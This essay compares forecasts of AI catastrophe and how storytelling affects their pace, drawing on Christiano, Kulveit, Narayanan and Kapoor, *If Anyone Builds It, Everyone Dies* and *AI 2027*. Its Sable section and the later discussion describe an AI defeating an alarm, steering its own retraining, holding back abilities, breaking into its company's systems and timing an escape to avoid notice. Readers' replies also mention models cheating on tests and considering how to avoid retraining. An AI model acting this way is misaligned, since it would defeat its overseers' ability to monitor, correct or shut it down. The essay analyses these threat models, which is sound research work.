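*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, caused by an abrupt, large-scale event, from an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The harms include disinformation, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, and a society could recover from any one of them. Kasirzadeh compares the gradual weakening to a frog in slowly heating water. Like Christiano's bang, an accumulative catastrophe ends quickly after a long build-up.

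She gives several reasons why researchers have neglected it, and none of them involves stories. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who works on extinction risk and defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which excludes a series of smaller events that add up to something terrible. Researchers on extinction risk have mostly thought about a single AI agent pursuing a goal, while researchers on AI's social harms have looked at many kinds of system. The two groups also tend to hold different moral views and don't talk to each other much. In 2023, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and he did not regard hers as "existentially serious".

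*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and others, describes a catastrophe that needs no hostile AI and no sudden advance. Machines become more competitive than people at work, decision-making, art and even companionship, and human influence over the economy, culture and government declines as a result. For example, a government that depends on its people's taxes and labour has a strong reason to keep them reasonably content, and that reason weakens if machines supply both. According to the paper, scenarios of AI catastrophe usually involve a sudden loss of control, because AI suddenly becomes more capable or many systems betray people together. Kulveit and his colleagues expected readers to find a slow loss of control implausible because new technology has usually made people better off.

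Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) describes how people deflected the argument in conversation. He called one pattern a shell game, after the trick in which a pea is always under a different cup. When he explained how people might lose influence in one part of society, his listeners assumed that another part would fix it. Someone might say that governments will share out the wealth that AI creates. Asked why governments would still listen to people without jobs, they might say that voters or public opinion will make them. Kulveit says this is only his impression, though his co-writers had noticed some of the same habits. If he is right, dullness was not the obstacle, because people engaged with the scenario but avoided its hardest part.

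| Account | How people lose control | How it ends | What the writers blame for the neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | AI pursues what is easy to measure, or seeks influence | In a slow loss of influence or a sudden collapse | A stereotyped image of AI catastrophe |
| Liu and colleagues | Fragile institutions and infrastructure fail | Often slowly, though a small shock can be enough | A focus on single hazards |
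| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms weaken society | In a collapse after a triggering event | Definitions, models of AI, and divided research communities |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Machines replace people in most roles | Without any decisive event | An assumption that control will go suddenly, and faith in past progress |

### How late the gradual accounts came

If people overlook gradual failure, accounts of it should have come later or received less attention. The idea of gradual takeoff did not come late. In 1863 Butler imagined machines slowly gaining the upper hand, and in 2008 Hanson defended gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky. But detailed accounts of how a gradual process could end in catastrophe did come later. Yudkowsky was warning of sudden disaster by 2008, and Bostrom's book appeared in 2014. Liu and colleagues gave their talk on gradual failure in 2016, and Christiano published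 his post in 2019. In August 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?* still described gradual disempowerment scenarios as a new class.

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 researchers on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. One was a single AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's book. Two others were Christiano's whimper and bang. The rest were a war that AI had made worse, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

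The median estimates for the five named scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 percent, so specialists thought the whimper about as likely as the sudden takeover. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* calls the sudden takeover the "classic" scenario that started the field, and concludes that people's concerns have become much more varied. Sixty-nine percent of the researchers said they had lowered their estimate for the sudden takeover since joining the field, though they may have done so only because they had come to take other scenarios more seriously.

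Attention was spread across the scenarios much less evenly than belief was. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wrote that the sudden takeover had received far more scrutiny than the others, almost all of which had drawn notice only in the previous four years or so. Their survey may also understate the neglect, because it told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour and so left out those who had given gradual failure little thought.

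But the same remark counts against dullness as the main cause. The scenarios that had only recently drawn attention included war and deliberate misuse, which are common thriller plots. Christiano's "bang" scenario also drew attention late, although he likened it to *The Terminator*. If people had overlooked gradual failure because it would make a poor film, the more exciting scenarios should have drawn attention much earlier.

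By 2025, specialists at least did not seem to be neglecting gradual failure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a paper that sorts AI disasters by their features, includes a separate pathway for gradual loss of control. In that pathway, AI becomes capable enough for wide use and takes over most paid work, and people can no longer afford what they need to survive.

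### Other explanations for the delay

The fast scenario may have come first because it was easier to work out in advance. Good and Yudkowsky could reason about a machine that improves itself long before anyone had built a capable AI. Christiano's "whimper" scenario, in which trained systems spread through companies, police forces and governments, was easier to imagine once machine learning had become useful. This explains only part of why the gradual scenario came later, because Christiano said none of his concerns were novel. He also thought the danger from influence-seeking systems did not depend on the details of machine learning.

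Gradual failure is also harder to specify than a sudden takeover by one AI at one decisive moment, because it involves thousands of systems and institutions and it is hard to say when the catastrophe has happened. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists several features of gradual loss of control as "variable", including how competent the AI is and whether people or machines cause the harm. One reader of Christiano's 2018 post on takeoff speeds called fast takeoff a simplifying assumption, because he felt unable to predict what would happen while AI was transforming the world but not yet superintelligent.

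Researchers may have concentrated on sudden takeovers because having few characters and a clear turning point makes a scenario easier to analyse. The same features make a scenario easier to film, so this explanation is hard to distinguish from good-story bias.

Gradual failure also resembles ordinary politics. Christiano pointed out that, in the short term, an AI-driven loss of control would look much like companies lobbying against the public interest. People who notice it will probably call it corruption or inequality and campaign against it as such. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk consists of harms that other researchers already study in great detail. So perhaps most people noticed the harms but neglected to ask whether they could add up to something permanent.

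People also get used to gradual change. The New York Times' *How the Brain Encourages Us to Ignore Rising Injustice* (2024), an opinion piece about politics, quotes a man who had lived in Nazi Germany. He said that each act was "only a little worse" than the last, and that the hundreds of small steps prepared people not to be shocked by the next one. People living through a gradual loss of control might well get used to it in the same way. This does not explain why readers would overlook a forecast of one, because a forecast presents the first and last steps together. In the years ahead, getting used to AI could matter more than finding the scenario dull.

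### What people heard in the word "slow"

People may instead trust gradual forecasts too much because they sound calm. Some of the best evidence for this is a comment under Christiano's 2018 post. The reader said that when he heard about slow takeoff, he usually got a vague sense that it was not worth worrying about, because "our usual institutions will be able to handle it". But Christiano thought people would have only a few years to experiment and respond, while the world changed so fast that they could easily fail.

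Another reader objected that "slow takeoff" made him think of science fiction in which robots as clever as people have been around for decades or centuries. So the gradual view has a familiar story too, one in which society has plenty of time to adapt. In reply to a similar comment, Christiano said that some people do use the term to mean that there will never be a singularity, but that this was unusual among the people he was arguing with.

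The word "slow" could also make the view look worse. A third reader had thought slow takeoff was the view of people who didn't appreciate how capable AI might become. Christiano's post changed his mind, mostly because of its argument about chimpanzees and humans, but also because he now saw that a slow takeoff would mean more change, sooner. Another reader, who already knew Christiano's opinion, expected a post with this much work behind it to be more convincing, and became more inclined towards fast takeoff. Neither man mentioned how the forecasts sounded, though people don't always know what has persuaded them.

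In his exchange with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected to the phrase that had impressed the third reader, calling it "disingenuous" to say that slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner. Suppose one forecaster expects almost no change until superintelligence appears in 2040, and another expects superintelligence that same year after four years of upheaval. In that case, the gradual view puts large effects earlier, in 2036. But if the second forecaster expects superintelligence only in 2050, the upheaval begins in 2046, six years after the first forecaster's superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought that people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected everything to happen later, so the phrase made their view sound more urgent than it was.

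His objection is fair against anyone who holds both opinions, but gradual takeoff doesn't require late superintelligence. Even so, two people could read Christiano's post and draw opposite lessons about urgency without disagreeing about anything in it, if one measured time from today and the other measured it backwards from superintelligence.

Yudkowsky also thought the gradual view benefited from treating smooth change as the default. In his reading, Christiano dismissed the jump from chimpanzees to humans because evolution differs from engineering, then went back to expecting smoothness without arguing for it. Yudkowsky answered with cases where a smooth cause had an abrupt effect. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. The attacks of 11 September 2001 did not require someone to first fly a small plane into a building and kill 100 people.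 He thought people could always look back and find some earlier step, but that this proved very little about how they would experience the change.

The charge is partly unfair, because Christiano supported his conclusion by arguing that AI companies, unlike evolution, are trying to build something useful. But a reader who already feels that change normally comes smoothly may accept the conclusion without checking whether the argument is strong enough.

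A straight line on a graph can also make growth look calm, even when that growth is accelerating. In the discussion of Christiano's 2018 post, someone marvelled at how straight the lines for economic growth and computer power are, and at one line that had run straight through two world wars. Another person pointed out that these were different kinds of line. Growth in output and computer power is straight only on a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the quantity, so it keeps speeding up in absolute terms. The line that crossed the wars was straight on an ordinary scale, where each step adds the same amount.

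Yudkowsky suspected that the gradual story had its own emotional appeal. Christiano had written that by the time very powerful AI arrived, everyone would probably be "freaking out". Yudkowsky thought it was pleasant to imagine that some big event would prove the worriers right and make the public finally listen to them. His counterexample was COVID, which arrived in fairly predictable waves while regulators carried on at their usual pace. He added that he was commenting on the whole document, not on takeoff speed specifically. Even so, his comment is one of the few suggestions that a gradual forecast might attract people because it is a satisfying story, and not only because it sounds sensible.

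### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff

The most influential sober forecast is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and, in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, object to both utopian and dystopian visions because these treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Their view also differs from Christiano's idea of a gradual takeoff. He expects a few years of upheaval followed by superintelligence, while they think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

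They restated their reasons in September 2025, in a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that AI affects the world when people use it, and that a long chain of steps separates a new ability from its effects. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide the chain into four stages, each with its own speed limit. The first is a new method, such as a language model. The second is a product, such as a code editor built around the model. The third is early adoption, when individuals start to make simple apps with it. The fourth is adaptation, when society reorganises itself around what the technology can do.

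If the four stages of an invention took one, one, three and fifteen years, using AI to cut the first to a day would shorten the total only from 20 years to about 19. Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages are slow because of laws, habits and institutions, which better software doesn't change. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are plain to everyone.

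They reject fast takeoff for the same reason. They think an AI that improved its own design would still run into these limits, because the limits lie outside the AI. They also thought in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to building such an AI. In a footnote they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against a fast transformation of the economy. It bears less on how quickly an AI could become more capable, and they stress that the effects would be slow even if abilities kept improving rapidly. Yudkowsky agrees with much of this, and wrote in 2021 that designing a vaccine already took a day and that the rest of the time was bureaucracy. But the two sides disagree about whether an AI could bypass the slow stages by persuading or deceiving people or by acting without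 their permission. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep AI under control even if its goals are not quite right, and that this doesn't look especially hard. Someone who doubts this can accept everything they say about slow adoption and still fear a sudden takeover.

A 2025 argument that AI is being adopted slowly includes two figures. Almost a year after ChatGPT users first got access to "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024. Adoption may have sped up since.

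They had to explain why so many people feel that adoption is fast. At first they attributed it to a cognitive bias that makes current change seem bigger than past changes people have got used to. They later decided that this was only a small part of the explanation. When home internet arrived, people had years to try it at work or at a friend's house while prices fell. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and people have to decide immediately whether to use it, so they feel rushed even if most decide not to.

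### Whether the calm tone adds credit

Some readers clearly liked the essay for more than its reasoning. A legal scholar reviewing it for Jotwell praised the title as a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase" and predicted that people would misinterpret it constructively. A reader writing for O'Reilly was excited by ideas that cut through "the fog of hype". *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the essay's continued popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and its writer includes himself among them. This is close to Alexander's theory that people reject inconvenient forecasts, except that here they accept a convenient one.

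These are all opinions about why other people, or the writers themselves, found the essay attractive. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a better clue. They noticed a surge of interest after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people found the model disappointing. They thought this was strange because their forecast doesn't depend on AI abilities reaching a limit, and they said a breakthrough the next day should not have made anyone more sceptical of the forecast either. If they are right about the cause, some people were drawn to the essay for a reason unrelated to its argument. Those people may have wanted a respectable way to say that the excitement had gone too far.

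Other readers had better grounds for trusting the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor met many people in charge of AI strategy in various industries who had thought along similar lines but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. The essay matched both their intuitions and what they had seen when their own organisations tried to use AI. That experience is evidence about how organisations adopt AI, but it is little help in judging whether a much more capable AI could escape control.

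The word "normal" in the title "AI as Normal Technology" seems to have misled people much as "slow" did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, and by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable. Their expectations for jobs are towards the more aggressive end of predictions by economists who study the subject. They said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have shown what they were arguing against. A reader who knows only the title could be much more reassured than the essay justifies.

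In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) call sweeping forecasts about human-level AI "speculative non-fiction". They may be right about many of these books and essays, but the label associates the forecasts with novels before the reader has looked at any argument. A forecast that avoids the label gains some credibility just by looking different.

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to tell a story about the future. When people who expect superintelligence soon ask them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, they answer that such scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. This protects them from the errors that come with detailed plots. It also gives critics fewer dated claims to check, so their essay can stay plausible for longer than a scenario that names a year.

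The essay has drawn attention despite its dull forecast. Within a few months, three opinion pieces in *The New York Times* discussed it at length, and *The Economist*, *The New Yorker* and *MIT Technology Review* covered it. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this to luck, because the essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. *The New Yorker* set the two against each other. The dull forecast may have become newsworthy because journalists could contrast it with a dramatic one.

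A preference for forecasts in which life goes on as before would not obviously favour gradual takeoff. In a gradual takeoff, the economy doubles in four years and many people lose their jobs long before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky's main expectation in 2021 was that the economy would keep growing at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly died. Someone who finds big changes hard to imagine could picture the years before the end of that forecast quite easily.

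On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky deliberately starts with the "easiest-to-visualize, closest-to-today situation", in which very powerful AI arrives in a world much like the present one, and then asks how the picture might be wrong. He treats it as a starting point for thinking, not as the most likely future. But people who skip the question of how it might be wrong would end up imagining very powerful AI in a world that hasn't had time to change, which is also how most films about a sudden takeover begin.

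## How turning a forecast into a story changes its speed

People in Silicon Valley got used to asking one another for their "P(doom)", the probability they give to an AI doomsday. According to the August 2025 article *the ai doomers are getting doomier*, Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15 percent. That number doesn't specify how the disaster would happen or how long it would take. A storyteller can't leave both open, because the events in a story have to follow one another.

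There are good records of how storytelling affected the timing of three forecasts: Christiano's post on gradual failure, which Vox retold as a news article; the AI takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book; and *AI 2027*.

### How Vox retold Christiano's post

In March 2019, soon after Christiano published *What failure looks like*, the journalist Dylan Matthews retold it for Vox as a disaster unlike *The Terminator*. Christiano's post describes a slow loss of control followed by a sudden collapse. Christiano thought Matthews got the slow part roughly right, but the sudden part became much milder in the retelling.

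In Matthews's version, people rely on AI systems, the systems fail, and society breaks down. Persuasive machines are still around afterwards, "giving advice that some of us will listen to", but people who can still ignore that advice haven't lost control to the machines. In the post, people lose control completely and probably can't get rid of the machines left after the collapse.

The word "influence" caused part of the trouble. Christiano was describing how some patterns in a trained system try to expand their own power, as organisms and growth-obsessed companies do, and he counted control of the military as a central example. Matthews explained it as influence over other people, such as a founder winning over investors or an advocate lobbying Congress. Christiano agreed that his word probably gave readers the wrong idea.

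Matthews also wrote that an AI seeking influence would become worse at its intended job, which would raise the odds of a terrible failure. Christiano answered that the real problem was a conflict between people and much more capable machines. A conflict has a point at which one side can no longer win, but a malfunction can get worse for years without one, so this mistake also made the forecast seem slower.

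Christiano couldn't tell what caused the mistakes. Matthews might have misunderstood the sudden part and built his article on that, or he might have wanted a slow disaster unlike *The Terminator* and described the sudden part to fit. The story would have changed the forecast only in the second case, and nobody in the comments had evidence for either explanation.

Some of the slowness came from the post itself, as Christiano conceded to Shulman, who had complained that readers overlooked the robot armies. Christiano singled out a sentence that begins "By the time we spread through the stars", which a reader could easily take to mean that the decline lasts centuries. He expected a robot takeover within a year or so.

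In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano explained why he had dwelt on the slow period. It was the last time people could still do something, and by the time robots were killing everyone it would be far too late. He also thought that people who picture killer robots underestimate the problem, because they assume the task is to give AI a goal that rules out killing. Finally, he thought his account of the slow part would be reasonably accurate whatever one believed about the singularity. These are good reasons, but none of them is a claim that the takeover would be slow. A writer can make a fast catastrophe look gradual by ending the story before the fast part.

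Shulman doubted that the slow period would last. If people still had fairly well-behaved AI, he expected them to use it at once to build better-behaved AI and undo the damage. If they could no longer undo it, he expected them to lose nearly everything.

In 2020 another reader posted a condensed version of the post and its comments, and this one made the story more dramatic. Christiano had written that people really would be getting richer for a while, but in the condensed version the good news is false and people's lives are miserable. It called the sudden part "failure by enemy action". A commenter objected that the AI systems in question don't hate anyone and that the label suggests an attack by hostile humans, but the reader who chose it still thought it was helpful and not inaccurate. The condensed version also changed the stereotype Christiano was arguing against, from a "malicious"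 AI to one that seems good and then suddenly turns evil.

These two retellings erred in opposite directions, so turning a forecast into a story does not always speed it up. Matthews was trying to counter the film version and failed, while the other reader wanted something concrete and added an enemy.

Denying the resemblance to films can cause the same confusion in conversation. A podcast host once said that he loved *The Terminator* and asked Kelsey Piper, who also wrote for Vox, whether the danger was real. Piper said that AI risk didn't look much like the film, and that science fiction about robots that loathe humanity had damaged work on the risk by making it seem ridiculous. A pseudonymous forum writer, skluug, would have answered that the danger was real and that the film's events might happen, apart from the time travel.

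Piper was right that the danger doesn't depend on AI hating humans. But listeners who hear only that AI risk isn't like *The Terminator* can't tell which parts of the film to reject. They may reject the war and the speed along with the hatred, as many of Christiano's readers seem to have done.

### Sable's sixteen hours

The middle chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, tell a story about an AI called Sable. Its owner, an invented company called Galvanic, sets it to work on hard math problems and leaves it to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable runs on 200,000 chips and reasons mostly in long lists of numbers, not words. If each list were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think as much.

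During the night, Sable's thinking changes so much that one of Galvanic's alarms, tested on earlier models, fails to go off. Sable now wants things Galvanic doesn't want, and knows the company will train it further the next day on its answers. So it words its answers to strengthen the thoughts it wants future versions to have. It solves a few of the problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture, because that would attract attention.

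The rest takes months. Copies of Sable break into Galvanic's systems and tamper with a smaller model the company is making from it. Sable also builds specialised versions of itself, including one for biomedicine, and a pandemic comes in several waves. By the end there are tiny molecular machines as strong as diamond, and everyone dies.

In Bostrom's terms, a takeover lasting months would be moderate. The overnight run makes it feel fast, although in the book Sable doesn't go from human level to radical superintelligence in those sixteen hours.

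The video channel AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video that also had to cover the book's main arguments. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the main changes and attributes them to simplicity and closeness to current AI.

| In the book | In the video | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Sable reasons in lists of numbers | It reasons in words and parts of words, as language models do | Both |
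| One mind runs across 200,000 chips | Many separate copies run at once | Both |
| Sable influences Galvanic's next round of training through its answers | It retrains itself directly | Both |
| Sable tampers with a smaller model and builds specialised versions | Simplified or left out | Simplicity |
| The pandemic has several waves | Simplified or left out | Simplicity |

The changes to Sable affect speed, although that isn't one of the reasons for them. A version of Sable that resembles a scaled-up current model makes the jump from earlier AI look smaller. AI in Context wanted viewers to see that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without a breakthrough in design. The copies also make Sable less like the single protagonist that Lee objected to.

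When Sable waits for the next day's training or another wave of illness, time passes and somebody might notice. Cutting such steps for simplicity probably makes the takeover look quicker and harder to stop, even if every remaining step takes as long as it did in the book.

### Whether the Sable story needs a sudden jump

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review in the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that the story depends on a fast takeoff that the book never defends. By her count, the idea gets two sentences in the introduction. Collier worries about superintelligent AI and thinks current safety methods might well fail, but Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they will fail, because humanity gets only one try. She thinks this claim makes sense only if the dangerous AI is so different from today's systems that people can learn nothing about it by studying them.

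She thought the evidence pointed the other way, since AI progress had been fast but had followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky had once expected AI to go from a village idiot's intelligence to Einstein's in almost no time, but she noted that it had already spent plenty of time between the two. He told her that his argument didn't depend on a fast takeoff, and she disagreed.

When readers challenged her on LessWrong, she withdrew part of this. Her drafts had distinguished between foom, intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, but she then used the most extreme wording, which she agreed was inaccurate. She still held that the story makes no sense without a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first very capable AI and everything before it. In her description, Sable wakes up overnight with a new ability and desire to escape, then takes over the world within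 months.

One reader replied that Sable's ability was new only in degree. Recent models had already rewritten tests to cheat at coding, and an AI with the same habits and far more time to think would look for ways around its safeguards too. Another reader, going through her summary line by line, objected that Galvanic's engineers had designed the reasoning in numbers, so Sable hadn't invented it overnight. He added that the story has three technical advances, not one, and he thought one generation of real models had made similar jumps. According to the book, Sable's rebellious thoughts weren't really unprecedented either, since models had been considering how to avoid retraining as early as 2024.

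He conceded that reality would probably be somewhat smoother. On current trends, he put the story at about the 80th percentile for weirdness, which is different from magic. A third reader defended a corrected version of her complaint. Sable begins to think in a new way during the night, which makes it more capable and defeats the alarm, so the story does contain a sudden jump. But the reader added that safeguards could fail without one. For example, an AI might develop sarcasm, and a humourless overseer might miss the change in what its thoughts mean.

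The second reader also argued that any gradual story must have a first moment when the AI realises its plan could succeed. He thought *AI 2027* handled this in much the same way. If he is right, a sudden scene is poor evidence that the writer expects a sudden jump in ability.

Suppose an AI's chance of escaping in a given month starts at 1 percent and doubles every month, reaching 64 percent in the seventh. The growth rate stays constant, but if the escape happens in the seventh month, a novelist will set the story in that month, and the earlier six will look like background.

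Whether people get a warning depends on what the AI does in those six months. If it tries to escape every month, it has only a 1 percent chance of succeeding before it fails, so the company will almost certainly see a failed attempt. If it can judge its own chances and waits for the seventh month, the company sees no attempt until then, when it faces a 64 percent chance of disaster. Either can happen with smooth growth. The disagreement over Sable is about whether AIs will try too early, and whether those failures would teach people enough to handle a stronger AI.

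Her critics thought that studying a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails would be informative but wouldn't give people experience with one strong enough to win. She replied that there might be no single level of intelligence at which world domination becomes possible, because it also depends on how people and other AIs respond. AIs could outperform human experts across a wide range of intelligence levels and still be unable to defeat everyone.

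She was especially doubtful about the biology. The biologists she had asked were extremely sceptical that an AI could do such work without many rounds of real experiments, which take a long time to set up. A story can hide this kind of delay most easily. The writer can state in one sentence that Sable builds a version of itself for biomedicine, and readers who have never worked in a laboratory won't ask how many months of failed experiments that leaves out.

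Her last objection was to the book's wording. Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI's abilities "deep" and the methods that contain it "shallow tricks", and she said those adjectives already imply that the methods will fail. She was right that the words don't prove anything. But the defenders' argument that safeguards have often failed unexpectedly doesn't depend on the wording, and she found it more compelling than the story. It supports the conclusion that people should be very careful, which is weaker than the book's.

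### The dates in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, and a series of AI systems such as Agent-3. The entries for the first two years cover long periods, such as "mid 2025" and "late 2026", but from January 2027 almost every month has its own entry. An AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, one that outperforms the best AI researchers in September, and superintelligence around the end of the year.

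The scenario's takeoff lasts under a year, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale, but the spacing of the entries makes it feel faster. This is partly justified, because AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, so more happens each month. But a history that gave one chapter to a decade and the next to a single week would also seem to speed up, regardless of the actual pace of events.

The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when researchers have found signs that the newest AI is working against them and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the company races on, and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the committee slows down and has more trustworthy systems built, and people survive, but a small group holds enormous power. Kokotajlo and his co-writers finished the race ending first, then wrote the other to show a more hopeful outcome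 from roughly the same starting point.

*AI 2027* has two endings, so readers can see that the outcome isn't settled. Collier contrasted Sable with several AIs that become more capable and more power-seeking over years, which gives people plenty of chances to catch them. She added in the LessWrong discussion that humanity fails in *AI 2027* for believable human reasons, not because success was impossible. But both endings share every date up to October 2027, so the scenario leaves much less room for doubt about the timing.

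Those dates were earlier than the writers' own middle estimates. They had chosen 2027 as roughly the most likely single year, but most of them thought it was more likely than not to take longer. In an interview with Ross Douthat soon after publication, Kokotajlo called the scenario a best guess with a lot of uncertainty and said he would now guess 2028.

The most likely year in a forecast and the middle estimate can differ by several years. In an invented example, a forecaster gives superintelligence a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 18 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028, 11 percent in 2029 and 9 percent in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the middle estimate is 2030, and the chance of arrival after 2027 is 77 percent. Forecasts of this kind usually have a long tail on the late side, because a technology can be delayed for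 decades but can't arrive before today. So a scenario set in the most likely year will usually show superintelligence arriving earlier than the middle estimate.

This problem affects when takeoff starts, and a similar one affects how long it lasts if a writer gives each step its most likely duration. Suppose a takeoff has four steps, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of taking two months and a 40 percent chance of taking eight. A writer who always chooses the likelier figure will describe a takeoff of eight months. The average takeoff would last 17.6 months, and only about 13 percent would be as short as the one in the story.

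If one cause sped up all four steps together, short takeoffs would be more common than that, but the average would stay the same. Forecasters can avoid the mistake by separately estimating the length of the whole period and checking the story against that estimate. Kokotajlo's team published separate forecasts of the start and length of takeoff alongside the story, so the example shows a risk of turning forecasts into stories, not an error the team is known to have made.

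The dates were also easier to pass on than the doubts. *the ai doomers are getting doomier* sums up *AI 2027* as a scenario in which AI becomes all-powerful by 2027 and then wipes out humanity. This is a fair summary of one ending, but it omits the other ending and the writers' view that it would probably take longer. The year in the title probably made such omissions more likely.

Naming the AI affects a forecast's speed less than adding a date or a turning point. Names like "Sable" and "Agent-3" suggest that one system matters more than the rest, so readers can easily forget the others that might interfere and may overestimate how certain the takeover is. A single named AI could still take ten years to become dangerous.

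### Arguments for and against writing scenarios

*AI 2027* acknowledges that many details of its story will be wrong. It compares predicting how superhuman AI would go in 2027 to predicting how a third world war would go, and notes that the American military still finds it useful to play out a war over Taiwan. Writing the whole sequence led the team to notice questions and connections they had missed. They also published concrete predictions and invited others to state their disagreements, so that people could check later who had been right.

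One reader's reaction to *What failure looks like* gives some support to the case for checkable detail. He went back to the post for examples of what influence-seeking AI might do and found the passages too vague to quote. They didn't specify, for instance, whether AI would need to control armies or basic infrastructure before a collapse became irreversible, and he lowered his estimate of the scenario as a result. Another reader agreed that the post was light on detail but still found it much more convincing than most descriptions of the future.

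Christiano was vague for a reason. In *What failure looks like* he wrote that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", although the danger would remain if influence-seeking systems kept appearing and nobody could weed them out. Describing a danger without a plot avoids this conjunction problem, but then readers can't tell whether the predicted collapse would take a week or a decade.

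Wei Dai warned that a vivid story about one risk can stick in readers' minds until they forget the others, and his warning applies to all three stories. He thought AI risk could take too many forms for any single story to cover most of the probability. In one of his examples, AI propaganda leaves everyone effectively insane. In another, groups of people leave to colonise space and each build a terrible utopia. In a third, AI-run companies merge until a single AI controls a country's economy and then turns on everyone else.

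Christiano answered that the merging companies would make his scenario worse without changing its outline. He said most of the other problems were separate, and that he had only been describing what happens if people fail to make AI try to do what they want. His post included that qualification, but Wei Dai had missed it, partly because of a formatting bug on the site where he read it. Wei Dai still thought a writer would have to stress repeatedly that the story was one risk among many.

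Nobody in that discussion tested whether one story crowds out others. The experiments on medical AI suggest that it doesn't have to, since readers of a story thought of more kinds of harm. A writer who presents several scenarios to avoid the problem would also have to give each one a probability, because the experts in Tetlock's exercises rated too many futures as likely when they considered several in detail.

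People who doubt superintelligence can write scenarios too. One story posted on the Effective Altruism Forum begins with an architecture firm that fires 99 percent of its architects and replaces them with impressive chatbots. The writer promises to analyse how likely the story is, calls it very unlikely, and then argues that it is more likely in some respects than the usual doomsday scenario. Readers know from the start how much to believe it, which is often not the case with vivid scenarios.

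Collier thinks small differences between stories matter because they lead to different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The largest training runs use tens of thousands. Collier argues that this proposal follows from their belief in a single AI that nobody could monitor or counter, and that could improve its own code until the number of chips hardly mattered. A government that expected several competing AIs to improve over years would have much more reason to pay for the safety research that Yudkowsky and Soares consider hopeless.

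## What surveys and measured AI progress show

AI Impacts asked AI researchers the same questions about takeoff in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI changed enormously over that period, but AI takeover films were familiar well before it. Researchers' answers might therefore have changed if their beliefs about takeoff come from evidence, but not if they come from an old memory of *The Terminator*.

### What AI researchers expect

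*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues answered. To keep the survey short, the researchers gave most questions to random subsets of the sample, so only about 300 people answered each question on takeoff.

The survey's questions start from the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One asked how likely respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be correct. The survey worded the argument this way: if AI does nearly all research and development, AI progress will speed up further progress, and in less than five years this could make technology advance more than ten times as fast.

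| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

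A two-year takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale, and none of these questions covers a takeoff of minutes or days. But someone who sees a 10 percent chance of a takeoff within two years can't consistently see a higher chance of one within a week. The typical researcher therefore thought a fast takeoff unlikely, though the answers don't show whether that meant a 9 percent chance or a 0.1 percent chance.

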